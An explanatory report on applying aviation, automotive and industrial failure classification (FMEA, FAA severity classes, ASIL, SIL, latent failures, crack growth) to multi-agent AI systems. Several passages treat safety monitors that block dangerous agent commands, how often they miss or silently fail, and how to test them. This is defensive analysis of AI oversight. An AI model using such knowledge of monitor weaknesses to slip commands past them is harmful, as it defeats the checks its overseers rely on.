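# Classifying AI failures by severity, growth and reach for safety certification

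## What a failure class is and what a certificate claims

In safety certification, an authorised body formally finds that a defined system meets stated requirements. Rules for aircraft, cars, nuclear plants, power grids and large batteries usually start from a list of the ways the system can fail. Engineers sort these failures into classes by how much harm each could do, and the worse the class, the more evidence the manufacturer has to produce. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual arrangement as a set of ranked severity levels, each with a maximum acceptable probability of occurrence. The number of levels and the probabilities vary with the application. A failure class therefore includes both a description of harm and a requirement that whoever builds the system must meet.

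A much newer question is whether this kind of sorting can work for groups of AI agents, programs that are built on language models and pass work to one another. Discussing it requires some older terms.

### From fault to failure

Moisture gets into the temperature sensor of a café's chest freezer, which is full of chicken. This is a *fault*, and it may lie dormant for months. Then the sensor starts to read −18 °C whatever the real temperature, and the controller stores the false number. Avižienis and colleagues call this an *error*, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Nobody outside the freezer can notice anything yet. If the sensor dries out before the compressor is next due to start, the error causes no failure, as happens with many errors. Otherwise the compressor stays off and the chicken thaws, which is a *failure* because the freezer no longer does its job.

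The chain then starts again one level up. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as an external fault in any component that receives its service. For example, the cook takes bad chicken from a freezer that seemed to be working and serves it, so the café fails its customers.

Aviation uses the word "error" differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for assessing aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an error as a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or developer. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. Research on AI agents mostly follows the computing sense, in which an error is wrong content inside the system.

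Three more terms distinguish a failure in a part from its consequences. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part or system can fail, such as "sensor reads too cold" or "sensor gives no reading." The second is safer because a simple circuit can detect a missing signal. The *effect* is what the failure mode does to operation. When the sensor reads too cold, the compressor stays off. A *failure condition* is the state of the whole system, judged by its effect on people, such as the café serving spoiled chicken. Several failure modes can lead to the same condition. The chicken would also spoil if the compressor seized or an employee left the lid open.

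The FAA assigns its five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", to failure conditions, and requires the analyst to account for circumstances such as phase of flight and weather. Older military practice assigns the class to the failure mode.

### The worksheet

Engineers usually work out the consequences of part failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The classic written version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The analyst defines the system, draws block diagrams of what depends on what, lists every predictable failure mode of every item, and fills in a row for each. The three example rows below are for the freezer, whose alarm has its own sensor, and show only the main columns.

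| Item and failure mode | Local effect | Next higher level (freezer) | End effect (café) | Detection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor reads too cold | Controller receives a false value | Compressor stays off; food thaws | Customers eat spoiled chicken | Over-temperature alarm | II, critical |
| Alarm buzzer stays silent | No sound | Freezer has no warning | None alone; if the sensor also fails, nobody notices the thaw | None until someone tests it | II, critical, in combination |
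| Lid lamp does not light | No light | None | None | Visible at once | IV, minor |

The "next higher level" and "end effect" columns list effects beyond the item itself. NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a draft from the Goddard Space Flight Center, instructs the analyst to write "None" at the levels an effect does not touch, so a reader can see from the row where the damage stops. Writing "None" amounts to a claim of *containment*, the ability to keep a failure inside a stated boundary, and somebody still has to show that the claim is true.

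The columns go up a hierarchy from part to assembly to whole, with no separate column for damage that a part does to its neighbour on the same level. The analyst has to record that damage as a second-order local effect or catch it one level up, though this hardly matters for a freezer.

The buzzer is a *latent failure*, one that no one has detected. Under the Department of Defense procedure, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, but must also consider a second failure if the first is undetectable and the two together could be catastrophic or critical. The NASA draft also assumes that failures occur one at a time, and it further assumes that all inputs to the item under analysis are within specification. It covers software, which the military procedure excluded entirely.

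### What a certificate asserts

An FMEA is the engineers' own working paper, while a certificate comes from someone else. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", as quoted in *What is certification?* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The standard defines attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements, according to the glossary page *Attestation* from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. A note adds that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

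An aircraft type certificate is an example of a full certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, it includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the FAA records compliance, and any other conditions. It therefore specifies a configuration, a use, a set of requirements and an authority. Because the claim is narrow, an inspector can check it by comparing the aircraft with the design on file.

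A benchmark score gives hardly any of the information that a certificate does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, reproduces a well-known chart by the evaluator METR. The chart plots the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. It is useful for judging what agents can do, but it doesn't show what happened in the other 20 per cent of attempts, such as whether the agent stopped and asked for help or deleted a database. Failure classes describe those failures. The score also doesn't come with an intended use or a standard that the system had to meet.

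A company's own safety report may contain much better evidence, but the company chooses the tests, what counts as passing and what to publish. In ISO vocabulary, such a report is at most a first-party declaration, and it counts as one only if it sets out requirements and shows that the system met them.

Real certificates can mislead too. IAF observes that certification is most often associated with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality. ISO/IEC 27001 is another, for information security. A developer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has satisfied an auditor about how it manages information security, but the auditor has made no finding about what the developer's agents do.

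### Severity, growth and reach

*Severity* is how bad a failure's worst credible effect is. *Growth* is how the failure worsens between its start and that worst effect; some standards call it progression. *Reach* is how many components, organisations or people the failure affects.

If the blade guard on the café's meat slicer snaps, the worst credible result is a badly cut hand. Severe injury is Category II on the military scale, and so is a serious case of food poisoning, so the slicer and freezer failures are in the same class. But the slicer injures one person in a fraction of a second, while the freezer takes a night to thaw and then harms everyone who orders chicken, and perhaps customers of the café next door that borrowed a tray.

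The two failures therefore need different remedies. An alarm at ten in the evening saves the chicken but doesn't help with the slicer. Splitting the stock between two freezers halves the number of people at risk, while adding a second slicer protects nobody. An engineer who knew only how severe each failure was would have no reason to treat them differently.

Severity and reach overlap somewhat, because some severity scales partly reflect how many people are harmed. The FAA, for example, reserves "catastrophic" for failure conditions with multiple fatalities, meaning two or more. Anyone who adds a separate measure of reach to such a scale has to avoid counting the same people twice.

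### Agents and their connections

Reid and colleagues define an *agent* as a language model inside software that runs a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the result. A *multi-agent system* has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this through messages, structured calls from one program to another or a shared folder. Two running copies of one design count as two agents, since each has its own context.

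Such systems were less common in mid-2026 than talk about them might suggest. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. Agents working for different employees could still interact by accident through a shared document or calendar.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, draw a multi-agent system as a set of arrows. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the output of the one enters the text from which the other works. The pattern of arrows is the *topology*. Four basic patterns recur, and the number of arrows differs a good deal between them even with only five agents:

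| Topology | Also called | Who receives what | Arrows among five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Pipeline | Each agent receives the output of the one before | 4 |
| Hub | Star, centralised | One central agent exchanges output with all the others, which do not exchange with each other | 8 |
| Layered | Hierarchical | Each agent receives the output of every agent in the layer before | 6, in layers of two, two and one |
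| Fully connected | Complete | Every agent receives the output of every other | 20 |

Papers use the names of these configurations inconsistently. Xie and colleagues use "layered" for a plain chain and "mesh" for decentralised communication generally, while *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reserves "mesh" for a looser network in which each of five agents receives the responses of three others. In the chain that *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes, each agent sees all the earlier answers instead of only the latest, so a five-agent chain has ten arrows rather than four. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a classification that includes a shared message pool, where there may be no direct messages to draw. An applicant for a certificate would therefore have to file the arrows between agents, because a name such as "chain" would not define a configuration.

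Which agent decides the final answer also matters. In *Corrupting Ties*, the fully connected network decides by majority vote, while the chain and the star rely on one designated agent. If that agent is wrong, the system's answer is wrong, however well the other four did. Topology also affects how far errors spread. When Xie and colleagues tracked a single false claim through four layouts, it ended up, on average, in 82 to 100 per cent of the agents.

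The terms from the freezer example also fit AI agents well. Suppose an agent wrongly writes that a program depends on version 2 of a software library, and the next agent writes code for that version. The first agent's failure has become an external fault for the second. If the second agent fails as a result, engineers call this a *cascading failure*.

There is a reasonable case that failure classes built for fixed machines carry over to interacting agents. Avižienis and colleagues meant their definitions to cover everything from single logic gates to computer networks with human operators. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, designers should assume that any single element will fail, however improbable that is, and make sure the result is not catastrophic. The principle does not require the element to be hardware. Aviation has also faced a milder form of the problem. In 1998 an FAA advisory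 group warned that methods suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated electronics and software. The FAA and manufacturers added checks on how such systems are developed and kept the classes.

The worksheet's ground rules are the larger problem. An analyst must be able to list an item's failure modes, but Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. The models' faults look like the ones Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, whose triggers engineers cannot systematically reproduce. NASA's assumption that inputs are within specification is hard to keep when each agent's input is another agent's output. Failures also need not occur one at a time. If an operator runs fifty copies of one agent, they all have the same flaw and can fail together. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail because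 they share a cause. Reid and colleagues also argue that failures in these systems "do not decompose across individual agents". If they are right, an analyst could fill in every agent's row correctly and still miss an important failure.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats part of this as a design problem, which is to find, for a given number of agents, a topology that is reliable enough when nothing has gone wrong and in which an error dies out instead of spreading. If such a topology exists, an authority could write it into a certificate as part of the configuration. Otherwise, the applicant would have to change the agents or relax one of the requirements.

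## Severity: ranking a failure by its worst effect

Most certification rules rank failures by severity first, and the US scheme for large passenger aircraft shows how the severity of a failure determines the evidence required. The current version, set out in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. Aircraft systems had become much more integrated since the agency wrote the original criteria in 1970, and it wanted to reduce the chance that a hazard would fall between the rules for different systems.

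### Five classes for aircraft

An applicant considers the aircraft's functions before its parts. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as steer, brake and warn the crew, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. They put each resulting failure condition into one of five classes. According to the FAA's circular, the class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and how much analysis the applicant has to do.

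| Class | Worst effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | Appraisal of design and installation |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | Appraisal of design and installation |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Qualitative assessment, or a good service record for similar equipment |
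| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Detailed analysis, and a showing that no single failure is enough |

Each probability is an average, which engineers calculate by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A major condition may occur several times across a fleet and a hazardous one a few times in the fleet's whole history, but nobody should expect a catastrophic one at all. The FAA applies the limits with some tolerance because data on part failures are rarely precise, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as "on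 the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes combined. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

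If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each could meet its limit while the total rose back to one accident per million hours. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the list of conditions, which is a problem for any system whose failures nobody has been able to list. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

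### No single failure may be catastrophic

A second rule for catastrophic conditions is that no single failure may cause one, however improbable that failure is. Suppose the failure of one valve would bring the aircraft down, and the manufacturer has strong data showing that the valve fails once in ten billion hours. The valve easily meets the limit of 10⁻⁹, but the FAA would still normally reject the design under its fail-safe principle.

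A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not occur. An applicant may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

### The class belongs to the whole aircraft

Suppose an electrical fault takes out one cockpit display, then a second, then the autopilot. The crew could cope with losing any one of them. The FAA has engineers classify the final state, in which two pilots are flying by hand with hardly any instruments. It warns that conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic together, whether one causes the next or they share a cause.

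The severity class already accounts for spread inside the aircraft, so an analyst who added points because the failure had reached three systems would count that spread twice.

The severity class also depends on whether anyone would notice the failure in time. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, losing that warning counts as major by default, even if everything else still works.

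The FAA's severity classes cover effects on the people on board and, where relevant, ground crew close by, but not the spread of a failure to other aircraft. If a bad software update disabled the same function on 300 aircraft in one morning, the class would be the same as for one aircraft. The 300 events would raise the average failure rate, but the class would not show that they had happened together.

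### Cars, factories and weapons

ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, combines severity with two other ratings. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure could cause harm. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver to avoid that harm. The three ratings together give either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

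Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the grid that converts ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) into levels. The level depends on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM, while a zero on any scale takes the event out of the standard. Steering that locks at motorway speed might score S3, E4 and C3, which makes it a D. If it could lock only in some very rare situation (E1), it would drop to an A, even though the crash would be just as deadly. If most drivers could also recover from it (C2), it would drop to QM. An ASIL measures risk, so it is misleading to read it as a measure of severity. The severity scale also gives one death and forty deaths the same rating, S3.

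Two of the three ratings depend heavily on judgement. Synopsys' *What is ASIL* asks whether "usually" avoiding injury means 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and whether black ice is as likely in Tahiti as in Canada. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results, but only for collisions involving systems that control a vehicle's motion. Controllability would be the hardest rating to apply to AI agents. It refers to what the driver can do, not the electronics, so agents that act faster than anyone can read would score C3 for nearly everything.

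IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics that process plants use widely, has Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a protective function, such as a trip that shuts off a boiler when the pressure gets too high, and specifies how reliable that function has to be. Intertek (2026) gives the bands:

| Level | Functions needed rarely: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Functions needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
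|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, "rarely" means no more than once a year. Severity is considered one step earlier, when the plant's owner decides how often such an accident would be tolerable. If the pressure rises out of control once in ten years, and the owner can tolerate a burst boiler once in 20,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

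The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, ranks financial loss and environmental damage on the same scale as injury. In the original 2012 text, a death and a loss of $10 million are both Catastrophic, the worst of four categories. The number of people hurt matters at only one point on the scale, where three people in hospital can make a mishap Critical. A mishap in which one person misses some days of work and recovers is Marginal. A matrix then combines the category with a likelihood from Frequent to Improbable to give a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The designated official may accept the risk at any of these levels. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for not adequately defining what to do at each level, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car safety standard.

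In the military matrix, a Catastrophic mishap that is Improbable and a Negligible one that is Frequent are both rated Medium. But the analyst must also record their codes, 1E and 4A, so a reader can tell them apart.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many FMEA worksheets combine three scores into one for each row. The team rates the row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*, and the team works down the list from the highest. Here are two rows for an imaginary customer-service agent.

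| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the customer database beyond recovery | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Gets the customer's name wrong in a greeting | 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

Suppose occurrence rank 2 means one task in a million and rank 10 means one in ten. Suppose also that losing the database costs $10 million and a wrong name costs $1 in goodwill. The expected loss per task is then $10 for the first row and 10 cents for the second, a hundredfold difference between two rows with the same score.

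Ranks only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily five times worse. Ranks of this kind usually behave more like logarithms, because each step up represents a several-fold increase. Adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent, so the sum in ISO 26262 is at least coherent, but multiplying logarithms has no meaningful interpretation.

Using the product also encourages the wrong repairs. If the company acts only on scores of 100 or more, the team can clear the first row by adding a daily log review. The review lowers detection to 4 and the score to 80, but the failure would still destroy the database.

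The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure has its own criticality numbers, but DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report* notes that they can't be compared across severity classes. The procedure offers a matrix as the alternative. In 2019 the US and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table that puts severity first.

### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

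Pumps wear out, and an engineer with enough of them can measure how often. A conventional program doesn't wear out, but if it contains a fault, it fails whenever the inputs and conditions that trigger the fault occur, and works otherwise. Its failure rate is therefore the rate at which those triggers occur.

Developers used to find such faults by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this is often impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It instead allows *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

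The more severe the worst effect of a software failure, the more work certification requires. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition normally gets level A, and software with no safety effect gets level E. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement in the code. Level B also requires them to cover every outcome of every decision, and level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

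A level A program therefore comes with a record of very thorough work but not a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours, and there is no accepted formula for converting one into the other.

Other standards make a similar distinction. *MIL-STD-882E* sets a "level of rigor" for software based on severity and on how much autonomy and authority the software has. Autonomy and authority would matter a great deal for AI agents. IEC 61508 separates the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that its developers achieve. The third edition clarifies the difference, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on it.

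### Three billion hours

Testing could in principle replace all this, so it is worth working out how much of it would be necessary. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none wants the largest p that is still believable, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. That means solving

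(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p the left side is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The same calculation applies to hours of continuous running. To demonstrate 10⁻⁵ per hour, aviation's limit for a major condition, a tester needs 300,000 hours without a failure. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to complete. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the cause produces a different system, so the count should start again.

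Aircraft makers get around this impossible test by combining parts that can feasibly be tested. If each of two channels runs for 100,000 hours without failing, the tester can put the failure rate of each below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the two fail independently, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail within the same hour, the combined rate is below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This calculation doesn't apply to two copies of the same program, because their failures aren't independent.

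### What this means for a language model

Language models are in one way easier to test than ordinary software. Developers usually run them with some randomness in the choice of each word, so the same request can succeed today and fail tomorrow, and it makes sense to measure a failure rate. It is also easy to run many trials. A developer can run 3 million tasks in parallel in a simulated office and, if none ends in the failure of interest, can estimate that its rate is below one in a million tasks.

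However, that result holds only for tasks like those in the test. Reid and colleagues noted that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so real users may trigger failures that never occurred in the simulated office. A new model version, prompt or tool requires a new test. A person or program also has to check 3 million outcomes. If the checker notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

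Development assurance is harder to transfer. A developer working to level A traces every requirement to the code that implements it and tests that code branch by branch. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no identifiable group of them implements the requirement "never pay an invoice twice". Aviation authorities are working on separate guidance for machine learning. Meanwhile, the ordinary code around a model, such as permission checks, spending limits and the stop switch, could already go through development assurance.

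IEC 61508 allows a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a plant's control system only if the system's developers followed the standard. If the same rule applied to a language model whose developers hadn't followed it, the lowest failure rate they could claim would be about aviation's limit for a major failure condition, however good the test results were.

The FAA also has precedents for parts of a system that have no usable failure rate. It considers it infeasible to estimate crew error numerically, so it lets an applicant rely on a pilot's corrective action only where the warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable. For certain emergency evacuation equipment, circumstances vary too much to determine a probability, so the agency requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. For AI agents, either approach seems more honest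 than inventing a probability such as 10⁻⁹.

Applying the rule against single failures doesn't require a failure rate either. If one unchecked command from an agent could release toxic gas from a chemical plant, the design breaks the rule however well the agent scored in testing. Adding a second agent as a checker helps only if the two fail independently, because the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent.

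### A rate per what?

A flight hour is a convenient unit because an hour in one airliner is much like an hour in another. Agents have no obvious equivalent. An hour of running time is a poor choice because a faster model takes more actions per hour, so its hourly failure rate rises even if each action is as safe as before. A task is also a poor unit because it can be anything from a one-line answer to a day's programming.

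The closest match is probably a rate per consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion. Similarly, when a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA does not let the applicant average it over the whole flight. Suppose an agent reads documents for ten hours for every payment it makes, and sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. Per hour of work, the rate is 10⁻⁵, which would satisfy the limit for a major condition, but only because the average includes the hours of harmless reading. Per payment, the rate is 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit.

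Rates per demand can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is in much the same way. If a monitor that blocks dangerous commands from agents misses one in 1,000, its failure rate falls within SIL 2 in the column for rarely needed functions. But if the agents attempt ten dangerous commands a day, that column no longer applies. One command then gets through every 100 days on average, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is some forty times the upper limit for SIL 1.

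Any rate per task or per action also leaves out the volume. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million tasks:

| Tasks per day | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in just under three years |
| 1 million | One a day |
| 100 million | 100 a day |

*MIL-STD-882E* defines each likelihood twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely in the life of one item, but "can reasonably be expected to occur" somewhere in the fleet. Aviation's limits already account for the whole fleet, because a catastrophic condition must not be expected to occur in the combined life of all aircraft of the type.

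A similar standard for agents would require fewer than one expected catastrophic failure over the life of the deployment. If the deployment will run N tasks, the failure rate has to be below 1/N. By the 3/n formula, a tester needs 3N clean trials to show this, which is three times as many tasks as the system will ever perform. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day for a year might manage the 1.1 million trials. A service that runs 100 million tasks a day over the same period would need about 110 billion, so it would have to rely on independent barriers in its design. The same model could have enough test evidence for the small firm and far too little for the large service, so a certificate based on testing would have to specify how many tasks it covers.

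## Growth: failures that worsen with time

A severity class records the worst effect of a failure but not how long anyone has to prevent it, so the café's slicer and freezer could share a class. Aircraft rules address this by limiting how long a failure can stay hidden and requiring inspections that catch damage while it is small. Car rules set a deadline, often a fraction of a second, by which automatic protection must act.

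### Failures that stay hidden

Some backup systems do nothing until the main system fails. If such a backup breaks, nobody notices, and the aircraft keeps flying with one system where its designers counted on two. The FAA calls this a *significant latent failure* if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events.

The danger depends on the *exposure time*, the time between checks that confirm the item works. If the item fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and mechanics check it every T hours, the probability that it has failed by the end of the interval is about λT when λT is small.

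In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a second, active failure at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together they are catastrophic. The FAA assumes a check every 1,000 hours, and the other rows below use the same arithmetic for other intervals.

| Hours between checks | Chance that the hidden failure is present just before a check | Catastrophes per flight hour at that point |
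|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 250 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Making the interval between checks ten times as long makes the risk ten times as high. The average risk over the interval is about half the figure in the last column, because the item has usually just passed a check when the interval starts.

The 1,000-hour design meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic condition, yet it fails in the FAA's example. The FAA acknowledged that before 2024 its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more failure to cause an accident. Under the new 14 CFR 25.1309(b)(4), manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden. Manufacturers are exempt if the system would meet the limits for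 hazardous and catastrophic conditions even with the hidden failure already present.

Paragraph (b)(5) covers a catastrophe that needs exactly two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- it is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup;
- once any one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", meaning on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
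- the hidden failures that could combine with any given active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The 1,000-hour interval breaks the last condition, and a check every 250 hours would just satisfy it.

These extra conditions are useful because an average can hide a bad arrangement. Suppose the backup is dead on one aircraft in ten and the main system fails once in 100 million hours. The product is 10⁻⁹, which looks acceptable, but a tenth of the fleet is flying without a backup. The limit of 1 in 1,000 rules this out. The 10⁻⁵ limit rules out the reverse, a main system that fails often with a backup that almost never does. A design that only just met both limits would have a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸, so one of the two figures would still have to be ten times lower.

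The FAA first proposed the limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where a catastrophe needed three or four other failures. The agency moved the broader limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

When a design depends on a periodic check, the check can become a *certification maintenance requirement*, a mandatory limitation for operators. The FAA prefers a monitor that reports the failure immediately or, as a second choice, a self-test at power-up or before the first flight of the day. It also accepts that more frequent checks are not always safer. If a check requires mechanics to take apart something complicated beside the runway, they may reassemble it incorrectly, so a less frequent check in a proper workshop is better.

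This also applies fairly well to the safeguards around AI agents. Suppose a monitor that blocks dangerous commands silently stops working about once every 1,000 hours. If the operator tests it once a week, there is a 15 per cent chance that it will have failed by the end of the week. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, the operator would have to test it every hour, for example by sending a harmless command that the monitor should block. Hourly tests would be impractical for an aircraft part but take almost no effort in software.

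### Assuming that a crack is already there

A crack in an aircraft's structure grows over time, unlike a failed backup system, which gets no worse. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, 14 CFR 25.571, requires manufacturers to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. The main method is *damage tolerance*, in which engineers assume that the structure will crack, calculate how fast the crack will grow, and schedule inspections to find it before the remaining metal becomes too weak. For parts whose partial failure might escape normal maintenance, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) has engineers start the calculation from the largest flaw that manufacturing or service would probably cause.

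A common formula for the growth is the Paris law, which the engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues proposed in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

Here a is half the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles. For a fuselage, one flight is roughly one cycle, because the cabin pressurises and depressurises once. C and m are constants that engineers measure for each metal. ΔK describes how much the stress field at the crack tip varies in each cycle. For a crack in the middle of a wide sheet, ΔK = Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the change in stress far from the crack. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

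As a worked example, take round numbers that are plausible for aluminium fuselage skin: m = 3, C = 10⁻¹⁰ (with lengths in metres and stress in megapascals) and Δσ = 100 megapascals. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack once it is 10 mm long, and the skin can no longer carry the required load once it is 160 mm long. The half-lengths are then a₁ = 0.005 m and a₂ = 0.08 m. Integrating the Paris law between them gives

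N = 2/(C × Δσ³ × π√π) × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂) ≈ 3,592 × (14.14 − 3.54) ≈ 38,000 flights.

The crack spends most of those flights being short:

| Growth in total length | Flights |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mm | 14,900 |
| 20 to 40 mm | 10,500 |
| 40 to 80 mm | 7,400 |
| 80 to 160 mm | 5,300 |

Each doubling takes about 30 per cent fewer flights than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. An airline that inspected every 12,000 flights would get at least three chances to find the crack. If each inspection had a 90 per cent chance of finding it and the misses were independent, all three would miss it one time in 1,000. Inspecting every 30,000 flights would guarantee only one chance, and inspecting every 40,000 might allow none.

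The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the stress were 20 per cent higher than expected, the 38,000 flights would fall to about 22,000, and the airline could rely on only one inspection. This is one reason the FAA wants measured load data, and tests to support the analysis.

Damage tolerance may be impracticable for some structures, such as landing gear, according to the FAA. Manufacturers can instead retire such parts at a fixed age. They divide the life a part reached in testing by a factor, normally starting from three, to allow for variation. A part that lasted 60,000 landings in testing might therefore have to be retired after 20,000.

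### Small cracks that join up

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died and eight passengers were injured. According to the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), the aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. Its flight hours would have been a poor measure of its condition, because the cabin went through a pressure cycle on every flight, however short.

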